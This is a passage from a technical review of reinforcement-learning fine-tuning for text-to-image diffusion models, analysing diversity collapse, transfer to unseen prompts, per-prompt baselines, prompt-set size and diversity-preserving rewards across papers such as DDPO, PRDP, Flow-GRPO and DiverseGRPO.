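DAV-KL reached a slightly higher aesthetic score than DDPO and lost less than half as much diversity, so less training on the reward does not fully explain its advantage. The figures for DDPO and DRaFT come from the last checkpoint before overoptimization, so further training might have reduced their diversity even more.

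These numbers mostly measure a shared style, although the paper describes them as sample diversity. With 40 prompts and an equal number of images for each, fewer than one pair of images in 40 shares a prompt. If all images of the same animal became identical while distances between images of different animals stayed the same, the overall average of 0.65 would fall by less than 0.02, assuming the distances within a prompt started at or below that average. DDPO lowered the average by 0.17, so at least nine tenths of the drop must come from images of different animals becoming more alike. This fits the repetitive backgrounds that Lee and colleagues saw in the DDPO and DRaFT images.

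#### Forty-eight held-out prompts

Kang and colleagues ran experiments with two rewards but held back test prompts only for HPSv2. Their method, soft Q-based diffusion fine-tuning (SQDF), runs one denoising step on an unfinished image and predicts the finished image. The gradient of the reward on this prediction updates the network, and a KL penalty limits how far the denoising step can move from the pretrained model. A second network, a consistency model, makes the predictions more accurate. A replay buffer stores earlier images so training can reuse rare examples with high rewards.

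| Version, trained on the aesthetic reward | Aesthetic score | DreamSim diversity | LPIPS diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQDF | 7.87 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Without the consistency model | 7.10 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Without the replay buffer | 8.06 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

Lee and colleagues measured an LPIPS diversity of 0.65 for the same pretrained model on a similar list of animals. SQDF therefore seems to have lost some diversity, though less than DDPO or DRaFT did in that study.

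Kang and colleagues credit the replay buffer with preserving diversity, but the evidence for this is weak. Removing the buffer lowered the DreamSim diversity score by 0.02 and raised the aesthetic score by 0.19. Across all three versions, diversity was lower where reward was higher, so the buffer may preserve diversity partly by slowing the increase in reward.

The difference was larger when each method could query the aesthetic predictor only a limited number of times. This test compared SQDF with SEIKO, an earlier method that backpropagates through a learned approximation of the reward. Both used a KL penalty. In one version of the test, their aesthetic scores were similar (7.87 for SQDF and 7.80 for SEIKO), but DreamSim diversity was 0.53 for SQDF and only 0.24 for SEIKO. SEIKO's images also matched their prompts poorly, with an ImageReward of −1.69 compared with 1.14 for SQDF. This combination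 of low diversity and poor prompt matching suggests that SEIKO was moving toward one image for all prompts.

The HPSv2 experiment is more relevant to unseen prompts, because Kang and colleagues probably calculated diversity on the 48 held-out prompts. They report that SQDF had the highest diversity at equal rewards, ahead of DDPO, DRaFT and ReFL, another method based on reward gradients. If they did use the held-out prompts, the choice of fine-tuning method would affect diversity on prompts that the model never trained on.

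This is still only limited evidence that collapse carries over to unseen prompts. The paper plots the HPSv2 results as curves but gives no numbers for them in the text. The experiment also doesn't compare the loss of diversity on held-out prompts with that on training prompts. If the diversity score pools all pairs of images, as in the aesthetic experiment, it would hide most of any loss within prompts.

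### The missing measurement

None of the figures above gives the within-prompt distance on unseen prompts. To measure whether this kind of loss carries over, a researcher could generate several images for each training prompt and each unseen prompt, using both the pretrained and the tuned model. If W is the average distance between images of the same prompt, the share of variety lost on a set of prompts is

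L = 1 − W(tuned) / W(pretrained)

The fraction of the loss that carries over is L for unseen prompts divided by L for training prompts. In an invented example, W falls from 0.60 to 0.20 on the training prompts and from 0.60 to 0.40 on the unseen ones. The model loses 67 percent of its variety on the training prompts and 33 percent on the unseen ones, so about half of the loss carries over.

The researcher should calculate this fraction separately for new animals, everyday objects and complex scenes. If the loss came from changes that suit only animals, the fraction should be highest for new animals. If the loss came from a general habit, such as using an empty background, the fraction should be similar for all three. Results for individual prompts would also help, since an average could hide a complete collapse on a few of them.

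Another comparison could separate the effect of style from other losses. Suppose a tuned model draws every toaster as an oil painting. A researcher could prompt the pretrained model with "an oil painting of a toaster" and measure how varied the images are. If the tuned model's toasters are about as varied, the loss of variety comes from using a single style. If they are much less varied, the tuned model must also have lost variety in composition, viewpoint or the toaster itself.

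This experiment would need little compute. Black and colleagues' prompt lists include 45 training animals, 38 new animals and 50 objects. Generating 32 images for each of these 133 prompts with two models would produce 8,512 images. At their reported speed of four seconds per image on an A100 graphics processor, this would take about nine and a half hours, plus time to calculate the distances.

### Would the remedies also protect unseen prompts?

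A method that preserves variety on the training prompts may not preserve it on unseen prompts. That probably depends on whether the method changes the weights and, if so, whether it limits the change for every prompt or only for the training prompts.

Search methods that don't train the model, such as DAS, avoid the problem of transfer. They leave the weights alone, so using one for cats can't change how the model draws toasters. In tests by Lee and colleagues, DAS reached the same aesthetic score as DRaFT without any measured loss of diversity. But the search has to run again for every new image, which makes generation slower.

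Limiting the total change to the weights affects all prompts, so it should preserve some variety on unseen prompts too, though perhaps more on some than on others. Clark and colleagues limited this change by scaling down the LoRA weights after training and by using weight decay, which continually pulls these weights toward zero during training.

DAV's search, SQDF's replay buffer and the usual KL penalty work only on the training prompts. They could help indirectly on unseen prompts, because a model that never learns to use one background for every animal has no such background to carry over to toasters. But training with a buffer of varied cat images could keep the model's animals varied and still leave its toasters less varied.

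The evidence on KL penalties is mixed. Zhang and Liu's comparison suggests that a KL penalty can limit how much a style spreads to held-out prompts. But a KL penalty did little to preserve diversity in the GRPO runs by Liu and colleagues, and SEIKO's images became very similar even with a penalty. A penalty too weak to preserve variety during training is unlikely to preserve it on other prompts.

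All three diversity studies also reduce how much training changes the early denoising steps. Barceló and colleagues start most of their training from partly denoised images. Lee and colleagues and Kang and colleagues use a discount factor γ, which gives early steps less credit for the final reward. When Kang and colleagues removed the discount, the model eventually reached a higher aesthetic score, but its diversity dropped significantly.

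This approach should help with unseen prompts because early steps largely determine an image's layout, whatever its subject. Barceló and colleagues tested the influence of these steps by starting each image with a DDPO-tuned model and then switching to the pretrained model. Even when they switched halfway through, the final images differed little from those made entirely with the tuned model, so most of the effect of training had occurred in the early steps.

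Training only on late steps still changes the early steps because they share weights. In the study by Lee and colleagues, even the version of DRaFT that trains through only the last step produced repetitive backgrounds.

A more direct solution is to use the pretrained weights for the early steps and the tuned weights for the rest. Clark and colleagues tried this to study how DRaFT works, and found that the tuned weights had to be active for at least the last 10 to 20 of the 50 steps to change the images substantially. A sampler could therefore use the pretrained weights for the first 30 steps, which would set the layout for both training and unseen prompts. This would probably lose some of the improvement, since they also found it beneficial to use the tuned weights early on. A shared style could still spread through the later steps. Clark and colleagues did not measure diversity in this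 experiment, so it is unclear how much variety the combination would preserve.

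## How the number of prompts affects training stability

In the 2023 reinforcement learning experiments, Black and colleagues trained on at most 398 prompts, and Fan and colleagues mostly trained on one at a time. Neither team reports trying a much longer list. However, DDPO depends on seeing each prompt many times, and Fan and colleagues found that training on several prompts took longer and needed more tuning. On a very long list, training can break down and leave a model that produces noise. This failure has a different cause from reward-induced collapse, so fixing one does not necessarily fix the other.

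### Why each prompt needs its own baseline

Some prompts score higher than others whatever the model does. In an invented example, pictures of foxes average 7.0 on the aesthetic predictor and pictures of bicycles average 5.0, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each subject. If the algorithm subtracts the overall average of 6.0 from every reward, even a poor fox image gets a positive number and even an excellent bicycle image gets a negative one. The update then makes almost all the fox images more probable and almost all the bicycle images less probable.

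The number that the algorithm subtracts is called a baseline. In theory, a bad baseline does no harm on average, because for any number b that depends only on the prompt

E[ b(c) · ∇ log pθ(x | c) ] = b(c) · ∇ ∫ pθ(x | c) dx = 0

The integral is always one, so its gradient is zero. But this cancellation needs a very large number of images, and a real update uses a few hundred. The noise in the gradient grows roughly with the average squared distance between reward and baseline. This average is 0.2² = 0.04 with separate baselines for foxes and bicycles and 1.0² + 0.2² = 1.04 with the shared baseline, so the algorithm would need about 26 times as many images with the shared baseline to get an equally precise gradient.

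This is why DDPO rescales rewards by a running mean and standard deviation for each prompt. These statistics are useful only if each prompt comes up often, because a standard deviation needs at least two images and the mean goes out of date as the model improves. The table shows how many images each prompt gets in the early experiments and in a hypothetical run on a long prompt list.

| Run | Prompts | Images | Images per prompt |
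|---|---|---|---|
| DPOK, one prompt | 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| DDPO, aesthetic reward | 45 | 50,000 | 1,111 |
| DPOK, MS-COCO captions | 104 | 50,000 | 481 |
| DPOK, DrawBench | 183 | 50,000 | 273 |
| DDPO, file size | 398 | 50,000 | 126 |
| Hypothetical long list | 100,000 | 50,000 | 0.5 |

DDPO generates a new set of 256 training images each round, so a run of 50,000 images has about 195 rounds. With 45 prompts, each prompt comes up almost six times per round on average. With 398, it comes up about twice every three rounds. With 100,000, it would come up about once every 390 rounds, twice the length of the run, and only about 9 percent of the prompts would come up more than once.

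### DPOK on more than one prompt

When Fan and colleagues trained on a single prompt, differences between prompts could not destabilize training. For their runs on 104 MS-COCO captions and 183 DrawBench prompts, they raised the number of images per sampling round from 10 to 45 to keep training stable. They also cut the KL penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.001 and generated 50,000 images in total instead of 20,000.

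They also added a value function, a second network that predicts the final reward from the prompt and the unfinished image. Training then weights each denoising step by

r(x, c) − V(xₜ, c)

instead of by the reward alone. A single network makes the predictions for all prompts, so what it learns from one prompt can improve its predictions for similar ones. It doesn't need a separate record for each prompt, as DDPO does.

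The value function also helped when there was only one prompt, raising the final ImageReward score for "a dog on the moon" from 0.86 to 1.51. This gain presumably comes from correcting for differences between unfinished images, some of which already look more promising than others, since a single prompt leaves no differences between prompts to correct for. The same effect could explain part of the improvement on the DrawBench prompts, where the value function led to a higher reward in less time.

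With these changes, ImageReward more than doubled on both lists of training prompts while aesthetic scores barely changed, so a policy gradient can improve results on nearly 200 prompts at once. Fan and colleagues tested the value function separately but not the other changes, so it is unclear which of those a longer list requires.

### DDPO on 100,000 prompts

*PRDP* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence that a large prompt set can make DDPO fail. It used DDPO to train Stable Diffusion v1.4 on more than 100,000 prompts from the HPSv2 training set, in one run with HPSv2 as the reward and another with PickScore. Each run generated 512,000 images, ten times as many as a typical DDPO run, but only about five per prompt. The trained models produced poor images that had little to do with the prompt, and sometimes pure noise.

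Deng and colleagues suspected that the baseline caused the instability. With so few images per prompt, DDPO could rarely use a prompt's own mean and instead subtracted the average over all 512 prompts in the round. To test this, they went back to a list of 45 animals and switched off the separate normalization for each prompt, and training became unstable there too. This is good evidence that DDPO needs the separate baselines, although it doesn't rule out other difficulties with the long list, such as its more complicated prompts.

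A shared baseline could also explain why the model ended up producing noise. A negative number makes an image less probable but gives the model no replacement to learn from. If almost every image for a low-scoring prompt gets a negative number, the update pushes the model away from reasonable images as well as bad ones. Deng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Training on a large set of prompts does not destabilize every method. Reward backpropagation needs no baseline, because adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt doesn't change the gradient of the reward with respect to the image. Clark and colleagues had already trained DRaFT, which uses reward backpropagation, successfully on the same large set of HPSv2 prompts in 2023. However, DRaFT could not replace DDPO for rewards that aren't differentiable.

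### Predicting reward differences

Deng and colleagues developed proximal reward difference prediction (PRDP) to train on long lists with any reward function. It starts from the best distribution under a KL penalty, applied to whole paths from noise to image. For a path τ that ends in image x, define s(τ) as the logarithm of how much more probable the path is under the tuned model than under the pretrained one:

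s(τ) = log( pθ(τ | c) / p₀(τ | c) )

At the optimum, s(τ) equals r(x, c) / β − log Z(c). The term Z(c) depends on the prompt and is too expensive to calculate, but it is the same for every image of that prompt. Subtracting the equations for two images, a and b, removes it:

s(τᵃ) − s(τᵇ) = ( r(xᵃ, c) − r(xᵇ, c) ) / β

The method trains the model to satisfy this equation by minimizing the squared difference between the two sides. If two images of a castle score 0.30 and 0.28 and β is 0.01, the right side is 2. The factor by which the model increases the better image's probability should then be about 7.4 (e²) times the factor for the other image. The comparison also serves as a baseline, because if castles generally score higher than toasters, both castle scores rise by the same amount and their difference does not change.

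In each round of the large runs, PRDP generates eight images for each of 64 prompts, scores them and compares all 28 pairs for each prompt. It then updates the weights and generates new images with the updated model. In a test on the 45 animals, training on new images caught up with training on a fixed set of 51,200 images in about ten rounds and then kept improving.

PRDP also clips its updates, which removes the incentive to move a path's probability far from its value at the start of the round. Without clipping, both PRDP and DDPO were unstable even on the short list, and PRDP's image for the prompt "A painting of a deer" soon turned into noise.

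With clipping, both methods worked on the 45 animals. The HPSv2 reward rose from 0.286 to 0.340 with DDPO and 0.347 with PRDP. On the long list, only PRDP worked:

| Test prompts | HPSv2: untuned | DDPO | PRDP | PickScore: untuned | DDPO | PRDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | 0.2685 | 0.2464 | 0.3175 | 0.2092 | 0.2032 | 0.2424 |
| Unseen, Pick-a-Pic | 0.2665 | 0.2501 | 0.3050 | 0.2082 | 0.1992 | 0.2344 |
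| Unseen, animation | 0.2737 | 0.2673 | 0.3223 | 0.2111 | 0.2077 | 0.2450 |
| Unseen, concept art | 0.2656 | 0.2558 | 0.3175 | 0.2062 | 0.2125 | 0.2441 |
| Unseen, paintings | 0.2654 | 0.2570 | 0.3172 | 0.2059 | 0.2124 | 0.2448 |
| Unseen, photographs | 0.2750 | 0.2093 | 0.3159 | 0.2172 | 0.1780 | 0.2387 |

PRDP's gains on unseen animation, concept art and painting prompts were 99 to 117 percent of its gains on the training prompts. The figure was 79 percent on Pick-a-Pic prompts for both rewards, and 83 percent for HPSv2 and 65 percent for PickScore on photograph prompts. The gains from training on the long prompt list therefore carried over well, but less well to photographs, as one would expect if part of the gain came from an artistic style.

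DDPO's scores fell in every case except concept art and paintings under PickScore, where the reward rose by about 0.006. Deng and colleagues still judged that DDPO had failed to generate reasonable images, so a slightly higher reward does not prove that a model still works.

An important weakness of the comparison is that only PRDP could always compare images of the same prompt. Both methods scored 512 images per round, but PRDP generated eight for each of 64 prompts, while DDPO apparently spread them over 512 prompts and so could almost never make such comparisons. Deng and colleagues do not report a DDPO run with eight images for each of 64 prompts, using each group's average reward as the baseline. Their experiment shows that DDPO's running averages fail on a large prompt set, but not that policy gradients in general do.

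### A baseline from each group

GRPO, the method behind most current reinforcement learning for image generators, uses this kind of group baseline. It rescales each reward using the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for images the current model has just made for the same prompt, so the prompt never has to come up again. Both *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *OP-GRPO* (2026) describe this as the standard form of the method. GRPO doesn't need the separate value network used in standard PPO, which cuts memory use by about half, according to *Learning What to Trust* (2025).

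A small group of images is enough for a useful baseline. If the rewards for one prompt have variance σ², the difference between an image's reward and the prompt's true average also has variance σ². Using the average of n other images for that prompt instead raises the variance to σ²(1 + 1/n), which is only 12.5 percent more when n is 8. In the example with foxes and bicycles, the shared baseline made the variance 26 times as large. However, a group provides no training signal when all its images score the same, even if they are all equally bad.

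Groups also reduce the number of prompts that a run can cover. A budget of 50,000 images in groups of eight allows only 6,250 prompt visits, so lengthening the list from 100,000 prompts to a million would hardly change the training data if the added prompts were of the same kind. The large PRDP runs made 64,000 visits. If they drew prompts at random from a list of 100,000, more than half of the list was never used. The stated length of a prompt list can therefore be much larger than the number of prompts used in training.

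*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) is one of two papers from May 2025 that applied GRPO to image generators on lists of 10,000 prompts or more. It trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write text in images, using 20,000 prompts for training and 1,000 for testing. The reward was the share of characters the model got right, measured by the number of edits needed to correct the text. Accuracy on this task rose from 59 to 92 percent. On prompts about the number, color and position of objects, accuracy rose from 63 to 95 percent. The public model's training list for these prompts has 33,199 entries.

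Flow models usually turn starting noise into an image without adding more randomness, but GRPO needs the probability of each step. Flow-GRPO therefore adds noise at every step in a way that keeps the overall distribution of images the same. It uses 10 denoising steps during training and the usual 40 afterward, so generating many training images takes less compute.

Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) used more than 10,000 prompts for each model in *DanceGRPO*. All images for a prompt start from the same noise and diverge only through the noise added later, so the group average corrects for the starting noise as well as the prompt. When they instead gave each video its own starting noise, training became unstable and the models exploited the reward.

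Xue and colleagues say that DDPO and DPOK become unstable beyond small datasets, and give fewer than 100 prompts as an example of a small dataset. This threshold is too low, since DDPO worked on 398 prompts and DPOK on 183. Xue and colleagues' own results also suggest a gradual decline more than a sharp limit. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, DDPO raised the HPS-v2.1 reward from 0.239 to 0.297, while DanceGRPO raised it to 0.365, so DDPO's gain was almost half as large. If DDPO trained on the same list of more than 10,000 prompts as DanceGRPO, it learned less but did not fail. In the AlignProp paper, DDPO also improved on 2,400 prompts, but only slightly.

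Group baselines don't guarantee that training stays stable indefinitely. *PCPO* (2025) limited a comparison using DanceGRPO and the HPSv2 prompts to 240 epochs because further training made the baseline's images worse while barely raising the reward.

### Breakdown and collapse

Training can be stable and still end in collapse. Deng and colleagues used DDPO to train a model on the 45 animal names with the aesthetic reward. They trained for 250 rounds, or about 2,800 images per animal, which is far more than DDPO's baselines need. The aesthetic score was high, but the model ignored the prompts and generated similar images for all the animals.

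PRDP with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.1) did the same and reached an even higher aesthetic score. The theory predicts this because PRDP changes how training approaches the optimum without moving the optimum, and for a reward that ignores the prompt, the unpenalized optimum is a single image. With β = 10, PRDP still improved the aesthetic score considerably, and the images still matched their prompts. Deng and colleagues did not measure diversity, so the cats may have become more alike even in that run.

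PRDP's large runs relied much less on the KL penalty, with a β of 0.000003 for HPSv2 and PickScore. These rewards vary over a smaller range than aesthetic scores, but the difference in range is far too small to offset the difference in β. A strong KL penalty therefore can't explain why these runs were stable, and their high rewards on unseen prompts don't measure how much variety remained.

Stable training on a large set of prompts doesn't prevent a model from exploiting its reward. When Xue and colleagues trained FLUX, an image generator, on HPS-v2.1 alone, the reward rose from 0.304 to 0.372, but the model's score on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the right objects in the right arrangement, fell from 0.659 to 0.561. Adding CLIPScore as a second reward raised the GenEval score to 0.687. The Flow-GRPO team found that diversity collapsed when they trained on PickScore without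 a KL penalty, although measures of image quality did not decline.

Differences in training stability can distort comparisons between prompt lists of different lengths. A DDPO model trained on 100,000 prompts might show less of a shared style than one trained on 45 only because it learned less from the reward. A fair comparison should use an algorithm that is stable on both lists and compare the models at the same reward.

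## What larger and more varied prompt sets change

The most direct published test of prompt set size is in *Lens* (2026), Microsoft's report on an image generator of the same name. After pretraining, the team used reinforcement learning to remove visual flaws. They argue that the training prompts should cover the same kinds of image as the pretraining data, because a narrow set could make the model worse at the kinds it leaves out.

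To build such a list, they began with ten categories, including people, animals, food, fictional worlds and text. They divided each category into dozens of subcategories and collected 8,406 specific items, such as "doctor" under occupations. For each item, the language model GPT-4.1 wrote one prompt that included one to four kinds of detail, such as color, number or spatial relationship. During training, a smaller language model scored each image against ten criteria written for its prompt and one general criterion, physical plausibility.

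### Cutting the list to a quarter

The team trained the same starting model on the full list, on half of it and on a quarter of it, each time for 180 steps. Each step of the main run used 48 randomly chosen prompts with 24 images each. If the runs on the shorter lists used the same settings, every run made about 207,000 images. The table shows how often each prompt came up, how many different prompts a run would have used, and the GenEval score.

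| Training list | Prompts | Average visits per prompt | Different prompts used (estimate) | GenEval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter | about 2,100 | 4.1 | 2,070 | 0.916 |
| Half | about 4,200 | 2.1 | 3,670 | 0.920 |
| Full | 8,406 | 1.0 | 5,410 | 0.930 |

The score rose only slightly with the length of the list. GenEval has 553 prompts, so with the usual four images for each, a score near 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.006. The difference between the runs on a quarter and half of the list could easily be chance, and the difference between the runs on a quarter and the full list is less than two standard errors. The run on the full list was also too short to reach every prompt, so it probably used only 2.6 times as many different prompts as the run on a quarter, not four times as many.

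The team also trained a model on the list without its text-rendering prompts, and it unsurprisingly scored lower on text rendering. The average score on CVTG, a benchmark for images with two to five separate pieces of text, was 0.832 without those prompts and 0.869 with them. The score on the text portion of OneIG, a broader benchmark, was 0.946 without them and 0.960 with them.

Lens presents both experiments as evidence that prompt diversity matters. But every prompt describes a different item, so cutting the list to a quarter reduces both the number of prompts and their variety. If the shorter lists were random samples, even the quarter-length list covered all ten categories. Removing the text prompts changes the coverage more directly, though it also shortens the list.

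Neither experiment measured the diversity of the images. The team reports a OneIG diversity score of 0.186 for the finished model, but none for models trained on the shorter lists. Other open models range from 0.139 to 0.365 on this measure, and these differences could come from their architecture or pretraining. The experiment therefore shows that a longer list slightly improves accuracy, but not whether it reduces collapse.

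### Training on 1.5 million user prompts

In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) used a much longer list of 1.5 million prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts that people had typed into Stable Diffusion. They held back 2,000 for testing. They trained Stable Diffusion 2 with a version of DDPO, using ImageReward as the reward. Training converged after about 1,000 rounds of 2,048 images, or roughly 1.4 images per prompt.

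The team had too few images per prompt to keep separate averages, so they rescaled rewards by the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch. A similar shared baseline had made DDPO unstable in the PRDP experiments, but here training stayed stable. The batches were four times as large, which makes the gradient less noisy. The team also mixed in ordinary diffusion training on 12 million captioned images. Without it, the pictures became grainy and less realistic.

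They retrained several earlier methods on the same prompts, including ReFL, which uses reward gradients, and RAFT, which repeatedly trains a model on its own highest-scoring images. They tested each model on user prompts from DiffusionDB and on PartiPrompts, a benchmark of about 1,600 prompts in a different style.

| Method | ImageReward, user prompts | Aesthetic score, user prompts | ImageReward, PartiPrompts | Aesthetic score, PartiPrompts |
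|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.170 | 5.783 | 0.414 | 5.269 |
| RAFT | 0.338 | 5.881 | 0.504 | 5.413 |
| Reward-weighted training | 0.438 | 5.821 | 0.624 | 5.363 |
| DRaFT | 0.818 | 5.645 | 0.632 | 5.279 |
| ReFL | 1.290 | 5.845 | 0.832 | 5.402 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.845 | 5.918 | 0.731 | 5.477 |

Even with this list, the gains did not carry over completely to another kind of prompt. The reinforcement learning model gained 0.675 on user prompts but only 0.317 on PartiPrompts, or 47 percent as much. The figure was 37 percent for ReFL and 34 percent for DRaFT. One reason may be that the untuned model already scored higher on PartiPrompts, which left less room to improve. Another may be that the user prompts are more alike than expected for such a large set, since many end in the same style words, such as "highly detailed" and "sharp focus".

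A long list of prompts did not prevent overoptimization either. Zhang and colleagues found that ReFL and DRaFT often produced overly detailed images with fine-grained noise, and that RAFT's training broke down. DRaFT and reinforcement learning reached similar ImageReward scores on the user prompts, but DRaFT lowered the aesthetic score by 0.14 while reinforcement learning raised it by the same amount. Because the prompts were identical, the difference must come from the training method. They suspect that direct access to the reward's gradient makes exploitation easier. Their DRaFT run also lacked the extra training on captioned images, which could account for part of the difference.

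Across 400 prompts, human raters preferred the reinforcement learning model's images to the untuned model's 80.3 percent of the time. They compared single images, so their votes don't measure variety.

### Variety lost on a long list

One of the team's measurements does concern variety. They used a classifier with four categories of skin tone and calculated how far a set of images was from an even split:

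S = √( Σₐ (pₐ − 1/4)² )

where pₐ is the share of images in category a. The measure is 0 for an even split and 0.87 if everyone has the same skin tone. They tested it on portraits of people in 100 occupations and on 200 other descriptions of people, none of them drawn from the training prompts.

After training on ImageReward with the list of 1.5 million prompts, S rose from 0.567 to 0.659. This is a rare measurement of lost variety on unseen prompts, and the loss occurred despite the large training list. The drop in diversity looks moderate, although the paper calls it drastic. If twelve of sixteen people have the same skin tone and the others are split two, one and one among the remaining categories, S is 0.58. If thirteen have the same skin tone and each other category has one person, S is 0.65. Skin tone is also only one aspect of variety, and without a model trained on a short list, we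 can't tell whether the long list made this loss smaller.

Zhang and colleagues also turned S into a reward. For each prompt, the model generated 16 images, and all 16 received the same score, which was higher the more evenly they were split by skin tone. The training prompts were captions of photographs of people, with no words for ethnicity or race. Training on this reward lowered S to 0.479. A model trained on three rewards (ImageReward, skin tone balance and the presence of the right objects) reached an S of 0.499 and kept 84 percent of the ImageReward gain. *Training Diffusion Models Towards Diverse Image Generation with Reinforcement Learning* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also scores sets of images, to counter biases such as gender and age bias.

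These results suggest that the reward affects this kind of variety more than the number of training prompts does. However, a reward for a set of images can only protect the variety it measures. A reward based on a skin tone classifier does not help preserve variety in images of toasters, or in the poses and backgrounds of the people it classifies.

### A million prompts from 450 objects

A large prompt set can have little variety, as the prompts for the third reward show. Zhang and colleagues joined two of 450 common objects with one of five phrases, such as "next to" or "near", to make over a million prompts like "an apple next to an avocado". They held back another 82 objects. An object detector scored whether both objects were in the picture.

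The detection score rose from 0.094 to 0.221 on familiar objects and from 0.102 to 0.231 on held-out objects, so the gain carried over fully to new objects. In Zhang and Liu's experiment with spatial relations, which used only 60 kinds of object, the gain on pairs of new objects was about two thirds of the gain on familiar ones. Training on more kinds of object may explain the difference, although the two studies used different models and the detection score did not check the objects' positions.

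Most of these million prompts add little variety. They have the same structure, and none of them specifies an action, a style or a setting. A thousand prompts from the Lens taxonomy would probably cover more kinds of image.

### DRaFT on hundreds of thousands of prompts

Clark and colleagues used DRaFT on both small and large prompt sets. Their runs on 45 animal prompts generated almost 180 images per prompt and collapsed under the aesthetic reward. They report no similar collapse in their larger runs on the HPSv2 training prompts, which generated 160,000 images, or roughly one per prompt or fewer.

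The longer prompt list may not explain the difference, because the reward also changed. The small runs that collapsed used the aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt, while the large runs used rewards that take the prompt into account. A fair test would have used the aesthetic reward with the long list, or compared the variety of outputs from two HPSv2 models trained on lists of different lengths.

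The longest run, which used the combined reward, lasted twice as long and improved agreement with some prompts. The tuned model almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, while the original did so less than half the time. The tuned model also over-generalized to simple drawings. A preference for detail can persist with any prompt list if the reward functions favor detail for most prompts.

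In a large prompt set, the kind of prompts affects how well the reward carries over. Clark and colleagues' model trained on Pick-a-Pic prompts gained least on photographs. The table compares it with their model trained on HPSv2's own prompts.

| Gain in HPSv2 reward | Trained on HPSv2 prompts | Trained on Pick-a-Pic prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animation | 0.083 | 0.068 | 83% |
| Concept art | 0.089 | 0.071 | 80% |
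| Paintings | 0.089 | 0.074 | 83% |
| Photographs | 0.075 | 0.048 | 64% |

Photograph scores could rise by at least 0.075, so a lack of room for improvement can't explain the smaller gain after training on Pick-a-Pic. Those prompts may have included fewer requests for ordinary photographs, though Clark and colleagues did not test this. Like the text experiment in Lens, the result suggests that training on a prompt list helps most with the kinds of image its prompts describe.

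### Why one kind of image wins

A longer list leaves one cause of collapse unchanged. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, explain it by dividing the images for one prompt into kinds, or modes. For the prompt "elephant", one mode might be elephants seen from the front and another elephants seen from the side. If mode k makes up a share wₖ of the images and has an average reward r̄ₖ, the expected reward is Σₖ wₖ r̄ₖ. They describe training with the equation

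dwₖ/dt = wₖ ( r̄ₖ − Σⱼ wⱼ r̄ⱼ )

which biologists use for competing populations. A mode grows if its average reward is above the current average and shrinks if it is below. As weak modes disappear, the average rises, so modes that were once above it start to shrink too. In the end, only the mode with the highest average reward remains.

The equation has a simple solution if the average rewards stay fixed:

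wₖ(t) ∝ wₖ(0) · exp( r̄ₖ t )

Suppose front and side views start out equally common and score 0.90 and 0.88. At t = 100, front views are about 7 times as common as side views, and at t = 300, about 400 times. The formula is the same as the optimum under a KL penalty, with t in place of 1/β, so longer training has the same effect as a weaker penalty.

This happens because the reward function scores each image separately. An image of an elephant from the side gets 0.88 whether it is the only side view among a hundred images or one of fifty. The score does not reflect how much the image adds to the set's variety.

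The number of prompts does not appear anywhere in this argument. To add it, let N be the length of the list and suppose that the model can adjust its images for each prompt c independently. The equation becomes

dwₖ(c)/dt = (1/N) · wₖ(c) · ( r̄ₖ(c) − Σⱼ wⱼ(c) r̄ⱼ(c) )

With N prompts, each gets 1/N of the training, so its modes change more slowly as N grows. But the same mode ends up dominating whether N is 45 or 100,000.

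The equation simplifies real training. A network does not adjust each mode in exact proportion to its share, two modes with equal rewards can both remain, and a KL penalty stops the process before only one mode is left. None of these exceptions depends on the number of training prompts.

In practice, a varied prompt list could still slow the loss of variety because opposing preferences cancel, as in the toy calculation. If the reward favors front views for half the prompts and side views for the other half, a general preference for front views doesn't raise the average reward. The network then keeps producing both views until it learns which one the reward favors for each prompt. A varied list doesn't help when the reward favors the same view for every prompt.

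### A bonus for rare images

The remedy in DiverseGRPO is to make the reward depend on the other images for the same prompt. The algorithm measures the DreamSim distance between all images in a group and sorts them into clusters of similar ones. An image in a cluster of n out of N images, where N is now the size of the group, receives

R = Q + b · √(N / n)

where Q is its ordinary reward and b is a weight, set to 0.7. In a group of 24 with 21 front views and 3 side views, the square root is 1.07 for a front view and 2.83 for a side view. Liu, Huang and colleagues give the example of an elephant seen from the side that appeared by chance at step 720. The bonus helped such views survive in later training.

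In the equation for competing modes, the bonus adds b/√wₖ to the reward of mode k, so rarer modes get a larger bonus. The modes settle where their total rewards are equal. If two modes differ by 0.5 in ordinary reward and b is 0.7, the worse mode keeps about 28 percent of the images instead of disappearing. But a mode gets no bonus in a group where it doesn't appear, and a mode with a 1 percent share is missing from 79 percent of groups of 24.

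The method also changes the penalty for moving away from the original model. The usual KL penalty divides by the variance of the noise at each step. This makes it weakest in the early steps, although the first third of the steps accounts for about two thirds of the variety. The new method drops the division and applies the penalty only to the first four steps.

| Model and reward | DreamSim diversity, Flow-GRPO | DreamSim diversity, DiverseGRPO | PickScore, Flow-GRPO | PickScore, DiverseGRPO |
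|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 0.128 | 0.152 | 0.881 | 0.884 |
| FLUX, PickScore | 0.138 | 0.158 | 0.875 | 0.878 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv3 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.845 | 0.846 |

Diversity was 14 to 19 percent higher at about the same PickScore, so slower training on the reward can't easily explain the improvement. The comparison somewhat favors the method, because the team removed the KL penalty from the Flow-GRPO baseline, saying it slowed training too much. The table also omits the untuned models, so it doesn't show what share of the baseline's diversity loss the method prevented.

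The main paper does not say which prompts the models trained on or how many there were, so its results can't show whether the number matters. However, the results show that changing the reward can preserve variety with the same prompts.

### Less collapse or less training

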